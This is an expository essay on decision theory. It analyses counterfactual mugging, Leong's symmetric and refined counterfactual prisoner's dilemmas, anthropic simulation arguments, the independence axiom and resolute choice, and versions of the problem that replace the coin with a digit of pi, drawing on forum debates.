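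The exceptions are a reason for caution in applying the strategy method to the coin flip. People punish others much less under this method. In one game where punishing cost little, 42% of participants punished a selfish move after seeing it, but none did when they had to decide in advance. Differences between the methods also seem more likely when people make fewer conditional choices, and the coin flip has only two. In a market-entry game, the methods gave similar totals but different patterns of individual behavior, which is a problem here because a link concerns one individual's choices.

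In one experiment, people both made a choice and wrote down a strategy. In the basic version, 3 of 31 choices contradicted the person's own strategy. When the experimenters recommended a strategy that punished uncooperative players, 8 of 30 choices did, usually because people had adopted the recommended strategy and then chose not to punish.

An experimenter could run the coin-flip problem without having to predict anyone's choices by asking participants for both choices before tossing the coin, then using their answer for the other side as the prediction. But because they would answer before the toss and their answers would cause the rewards, even a causal decision theorist would pay on both sides. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, warn that this method can give misleading results when a decision in one situation affects how much a participant values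 the outcome in another. In the coin flip, each choice affects the money in the other branch. Someone who agrees in advance to pay on both sides might still refuse after seeing heads.

If the agent is a computer program, an observer can run it on "heads", restore its earlier state and run it on "tails" to see what it does after each result. But the one-line and two-line programs described earlier would both pay in both runs. The observer would have to read their code to discover that changing one choice changes the other in only one of the programs.

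## Whether a link justifies paying for a benefit in the other branch

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails has no second choice to link to its present one. Its payoff is −100*t*, no matter how well it knows its own algorithm.

The predictor's forecast depends on what the algorithm returns on tails, but the predictor acts on it only if the coin lands heads. So paying is worth $4,950 only to an agent that still weights the heads payoff by its probability before the flip. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov ruled out one easy reason for counting that payoff by asking readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that quantum mechanics might allow. The agent therefore can't suppose that another version of itself is collecting the money.

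Leong's critic therefore thought an agent could consistently pay in the symmetric problem and refuse in this one. Leong agreed that paying in the first doesn't require paying in the second, but he thought the symmetric problem still removed the strongest objection to paying, which is that an agent that knows the coin landed tails needn't care what would have happened on heads. He took this objection to rest on the principle that one should consider only the branches that fit what one knows. He argued that anyone who follows this principle in the symmetric problem refuses whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so gets nothing.

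His claim is too strong, because it treats as one the two meanings of "considering other branches" that the critic had separated. In the symmetric problem, the agent has to consider what it would have done on tails, since a predictor has acted on that. It doesn't have to value money it would have received there, and the objection to paying in counterfactual mugging is only about valuing such money. Another forum participant similarly argued that someone who pays only in the symmetric problem will probably say that paying is guaranteed to be better even in the branch they are in, so the example gives them no reason to care about any other.

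### Endorsing payment in advance

Few people dispute that an agent that hears about the game before the flip should commit to paying if it can. Nesov suggested a contract under which the agent would lose $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay the predictor. The hard case is an agent that first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

One commenter on Nesov's post suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor apologizes and explains that it would have given you $10,000, but it found that you would have refused to pay on tails. The commenter argued that you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person requires paying when the coin does land tails.

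Another commenter gave a more familiar example. While you are out, a neighbor spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they also have to go on living next to him, and the lottery would have paid out whether or not they were willing to reimburse him, while the predictor rewards only people who would have paid.

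In a question he posted on 17 December 2019, four days before he published the symmetric problem, Leong went through several arguments for paying. He thought the appeal to commitment worked better in Newcomb's problem than in counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed to taking one box finds that it had, in effect, done so, and collects the million, whereas an agent in counterfactual mugging can act as though it had made no commitment, find that it had made none, and keep its $100. He also rejected the suggestion that we simply care about our counterfactual selves, because we can easily imagine an agent that doesn't.

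He allowed that someone facing the problem in real life should pay if there was even a 1-in-50 chance that the case for refusing was mistaken. This is almost exactly the break-even point if we weight the two views by their probabilities, since 2% of $4,950 is $99 and 98% of $100 is $98. But hedging this way doesn't settle which view is right.

The longest reply came from a forum writer who argued that people think about decision theory to guide choices they will make later. Before any predictor has approached them, they can see that being willing to pay does better on average. It therefore counts against a decision procedure if someone following it would commit in advance to paying but refuse when the time came.

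The writer accepted that new information can be a good reason to change one's mind. For example, someone on the way to a grocery store should turn back on learning that it is closed. But they should not set out believing that they ought to go even if it is closed, and then turn back on learning that it is. The writer thought a causal decision theorist makes this mistake in counterfactual mugging, by wanting their future self to pay if the coin lands tails and then refusing when they learn that it did.

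Leong objected that the argument was circular. It was supposed to show that an agent on tails should take the heads branch into account, on the grounds that paying does better on average. But that average includes the payoff on heads, so it is relevant only if the heads branch already counts.

The writer answered that the average was the natural measure for anyone thinking ahead, as both of them were doing. He added that the possibility of heads was part of the problem, since a predictor who demanded $100 without tossing a coin would pose a different problem. He then made the same charge against Leong, because Leong was judging the choice from within the observed branch, and whether to do that was the question in dispute. Leong admitted that he had no first-principles argument for his starting point. He thought an average person would start there, and he was looking for an argument strong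 enough to change that person's mind.

Both charges of circularity are fair, because neither a calculation that averages over the two branches nor one confined to the observed branch can settle whether an agent should average over them. As the writer argued and Leong accepted, thinking ahead gives people a reason to adopt a policy of paying in any counterfactual mugging they might face later. But this argument gives no such reason to an agent that first thinks about the matter after seeing tails.

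The writer conceded that the agent could reasonably refuse a few times while it was still learning how to decide, and that no behavior was unreasonable in a true one-off case where it had learned nothing beforehand. Leong replied that this seemed to permit refusing in the very case he was asking about. He suggested raising the stakes, so that the agent must lose a hand on tails to have its life saved on heads. He thought the agent would be strongly tempted to keep the hand, and asked why a commitment it would have made, but didn't, should stop it.

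A planner still has to decide how early to choose its policy. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose the agent chooses before it knows which predictor it will meet, and it will meet No-mega with probability *p* and the original predictor otherwise. Paying is then worth $4,950(1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

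When the agent then meets the original predictor and learns that the coin landed tails, it can plan with the old value of *p* or with everything it now knows. One participant found both options unattractive. If the agent uses the old value, it relies on odds that it knows are out of date, and whether it pays depends on how common No-megas are, although it hasn't met one. If it uses everything it knows, it knows that paying will cost it $100 and gain it nothing. A planner could instead let the agent consider which predictor it has met but not how the coin landed, but would have to explain why it treats the two facts differently.

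### The possibility of being the simulation

If the predictor forecasts by running simulations, an agent that sees tails can have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on averaging over a branch it knows to be unreal. When the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates the agent seeing tails and watches what it does. So an agent that sees tails might be real, in which case the coin landed tails, or simulated, in which case it landed heads.

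*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the figures for Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing has a 50% chance of bringing in $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, so causal decision theory favors it by an expected $499,500.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If *s* is the probability that the agent is the simulation the predictor will act on, the expected gain from paying is:

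10,000*s* − 100(1 − *s*)

This is positive if *s* is more than 1/101 (just under 1%). When *s* is 1/2, the gain is $4,950, the same as the value before the flip. If the predictor runs its simulation only after heads, halfers and thirders agree that *s* is 1/2, as in the simulated version of the symmetric problem. If it also runs an idle simulation after tails, thirders put *s* at 1/3 and halfers keep it at 1/2, so both still pay.

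In this argument, the agent can't tell whether the real coin landed heads or tails, so it is no longer paying for a benefit in a branch that it knows didn't happen. The argument also doesn't need a link between the branches. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that an agent reasoning this way can affect either its physical choice or the prediction, depending on where it is, but never both. An agent using functional decision theory treats itself as deciding both at once.

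The argument also assumes that the simulation would care about the real agent. A simulation that the predictor is about to switch off gains nothing for itself when the real agent receives $10,000.

Another difficulty is that Nesov stipulated that the predictor is completely honest, and it tells the agent that the coin came up tails. This would be false if the agent were the simulation, so an agent that trusts the statement can conclude that it is real. A defender could reply that the speaker inside the simulation is only an imitation of the predictor, and that nothing guarantees the imitation is honest.

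The predictor might also work without simulations, for example by studying the agent's program. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that an agent should perhaps consider that it might be anything that will act exactly as it does, even a mere prediction in the predictor's mind. Few people who see a coin land tails will easily believe that they might be a prediction. If the agent is certain that it is neither a simulation nor a prediction, the argument gives it no reason to pay.

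### What an observation does to an agent's concerns

Leong's refined problem of 2026 was a response to a forum post by Ihor Kendiukhov, *On The Independence Axiom*, about the foundations of expected utility theory. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when both otherwise give you the same third gamble, whatever it is. This is unrelated to treating two choices as independent. The axiom is one of four from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximizing expected utility.

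Kendiukhov discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who derived the axiom from two assumptions about choices made in stages. The first is dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plans one has made. The second is consequentialism, which in decision theory, unlike in ethics, means choosing at each stage by looking only at what is still possible from there on. Kendiukhov would give up consequentialism and keep dynamic consistency. He favors Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence and sticks to it even if a step looks bad when the agent reaches it.

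Kendiukhov also drew on a December 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant on the forum post *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. Garrabrant claimed that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds in which it observed something different. He thought that agents that are stable under reflection keep caring about those worlds, and concluded that expected utility maximization is a mistake.

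The coin-flip problems are better evidence against the assumption than against expected utility. In ordinary gambles, an agent that maximizes expected utility can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. The two properties conflict when a predictor rewards the agent on heads for what it would do on tails. An agent that sticks to its plan can still choose that plan by its expected payoff, as Dai's updateless agents do.

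Caring about unrealized outcomes is also compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if each "outcome" includes both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves this for agents that care about what would have happened if they had decided differently. The theorem doesn't cover other results of a coin toss, but we could describe the payoffs in counterfactual mugging in a similar way. Kendiukhov is wary of such redescriptions because if an outcome can include anything, no behavior could ever violate the independence axiom, and the axiom would no longer guide anyone.

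The philosopher Johan Gustafsson supports decision-tree separability, a principle closely related to consequentialism, and argues against resolute choice. In a forum exchange about a different axiom, completeness, he pointed out that resolute agents can't justify their policy by its protection against exploitation alone, because agents that satisfy completeness have that protection too.

Gustafsson's reply is less effective in counterfactual mugging, where satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent that updates on what it sees. Suppose such an agent pays $1 before the flip to sign Nesov's contract. If the coin lands tails, someone offers to release it from the contract for $50, and it accepts because this is cheaper than paying the predictor $100. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets no reward on heads. It ends up $1 poorer on heads and $51 poorer on tails, when it could have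 kept all its money by doing nothing. An agent that foresees that it would buy its release can avoid this loss by not signing, but it then gives up a policy worth $4,950.

### The refined problem

Leong wanted a case in which an agent that stops caring about the other branch ends up worse off however the coin lands. In the refined problem, the predictor asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage in the agent's own branch if its sealed forecast is that the agent would refuse in the other branch. Leong compared refusing to pressing a button that saves a trivial sum in one's own branch and destroys a great deal of value in the other. An agent that doesn't care about the other branch would press the button in both, so it suffers the larger loss in both.

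This explanation relies on the agent making the same choice in both branches. Someone who believes in the link can let the agent use that fact when it decides. On heads, its payoff is −*h* − 1,000,000(1 − *t*). If *h* and *t* must be equal, it loses $1 by paying and $1 million by refusing. Either loss would occur in its own branch, so it pays without giving any weight to what happens on tails.

| Problem and observed branch | Gain from paying, other choice fixed | Gain from paying, choices linked | Gain from a policy of paying, before the flip |
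|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, on tails | −$100 | −$100 (there is no other choice) | $4,950 |
| Original symmetric problem, on heads | −$100 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refined problem, on heads | −$1 | $999,999 | $999,999 |

So someone who accepts the link can pay in the refined problem and keep the principle that Garrabrant rejects. With the new stakes, even a very weak link is enough to justify paying. The refined problem is a difficulty only for people who accept the principle and also hold the other choice fixed. Counterfactual mugging is a better test of the principle itself, because the linked agent and the unlinked agent both lose $100 by paying there.

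One reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* at first saw no difference between the problem and a demand for $1 backed by a threat of $1 million in damage, and couldn't see how other worlds came into it. Leong replied that the damage happens only in the branch the agent knows to be unreal, but this contradicts the order of events he later set out. He also admitted that his edits had probably made things more confusing. Under the later order of events, someone who believes the choices in the two branches are linked should see the problem roughly as the reader first did.

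Another commenter asked why the refined problem should sway causal decision theorists who already know that they do badly against predictors. It probably shouldn't sway them much. In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay costs them nothing in the branch they observe, whereas in the refined problem it leads to a loss of $1 million in both branches. But they already accept a similar result in Newcomb's problem, where they expect to leave with $1,000 while others leave with a million.

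A separate objection was that replacing the reward with a threat changes the incentives. Paying people who offer rewards encourages more offers, while giving in to threats encourages more threats, so an agent might sensibly pay in the original problem and refuse in the refined one. Leong answered that we should assume that nobody will ever find out, that the agent can't discourage the predictor and that the predictor will never do this again. He needs these assumptions because refusing can otherwise prevent threats. In the blackmail story from Soares and Fallenstein, refusing works because the researcher leaves alone any agent that would refuse. Leong's predictor approaches the agent whatever its policy is, so refusing prevents no threats.

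Someone else asked whether the predictor could be perfect if the agent tried to predict the predictor. This might run into the halting problem, which is that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Leong proposed a time limit, after which the predictor would treat silence as refusal. The commenter replied that this changed the question to what an imperfect reasoner should do. However, an agent that simply compares $1 with $1 million doesn't need to predict the predictor's reasoning, and it still has to decide whether to let *t* change with *h*.

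### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov described a version of counterfactual mugging that uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is 8, and because it is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 on finding it even. We can imagine the coin landing the other way without contradiction, but an odd 10,000th digit is logically impossible.

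Nesov used the next digit, which is 5, to explain how the predictor makes its forecast. To decide whether to give the reward, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if this digit were even. It takes the agent's program, replaces the result of the digit calculation with "even" and runs the rest. An agent with the rule "pay only if the digit is odd" refuses in this altered run, so it gets no reward.

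The predictor could instead tell a simulated agent that the digit is even and let it check. An agent could then follow the rule "pay only if the digit is odd." If the digit is odd, the simulated agent discovers this and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent discovers this and keeps its $100. For someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, this rule is worth $5,000, slightly more than the $4,950 from always paying. A participant in the early discussions of Dai's theory used this reasoning to argue that agents should act on the results of their own calculations.

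So the right choice depends on how the predictor handles the impossible case. In the forum discussion *should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), one participant concluded that the problem is not well defined for an agent that verifies the digit. If the digit is odd, we can't ask what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because checking would have shown that it was odd. The question makes sense if the agent believes what the predictor says about the digit without checking. It also makes sense if the agent's check goes wrong, but then the agent has to doubt its own mental processes.

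When its calculation returns "even", an agent facing Nesov's predictor can't tell whether the digit is even or the predictor has overwritten the result. One commenter suggested that the agent should therefore act as though it didn't know the digit, and pay. This is the simulation argument again, except that the agent is unsure of its arithmetic as well as its location.

Leong avoided the impossible world by asking what the agent's program would return if it received the input "the digit is odd", which has an answer because a program can receive a false input. He then built a symmetric version in which the predictor asks for $100 whether the digit is even or odd, and rewards the agent if it would have paid on the opposite input. An agent that always pays nets $9,900 whatever the digit is, and one that never pays gets nothing. Leong took this as a reason to pay in Nesov's version too.

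He also questioned how different a digit is from a coin. If the universe is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed any other way either. The remaining difference is that two consistent worlds fit what the agent knows about the coin, while only one fits what it knows about the digit, and the agent lacks the computing power to tell which.

The argument for the link carries over easily to Leong's symmetric version. The agent needs only a fact about what its own program would return on a different input, and it receives the reward in the world it lives in. But in Nesov's version, an agent that pays gives up real money for a payoff in a world that can't exist. A planner justifies this by the 50% probability that the agent assigned to that world before it did the calculation. An agent that always kept to those probabilities would go on paying even after the digit had become as obvious to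 it as 2 + 2 = 4. One defender of paying, however, thought it sensible to refuse if the predictor used the first digit of pi.

The card game from *Embedded Agency* raises the same issue in a more natural setting. Suppose a computer deals Alice's card by a calculation that neither player can do. If she holds a low card, it was mathematically impossible for her to hold a high one. She still has the same reason as before to adopt a policy of hiding low cards, because the second player doesn't know the result of the calculation and bases his estimate on how she plays. Leong replied that in a single game she has no reason to hide a low card unless the other player is a powerful predictor. Even against such a player, once she has looked at a low card, she would lose less in that game by showing it.
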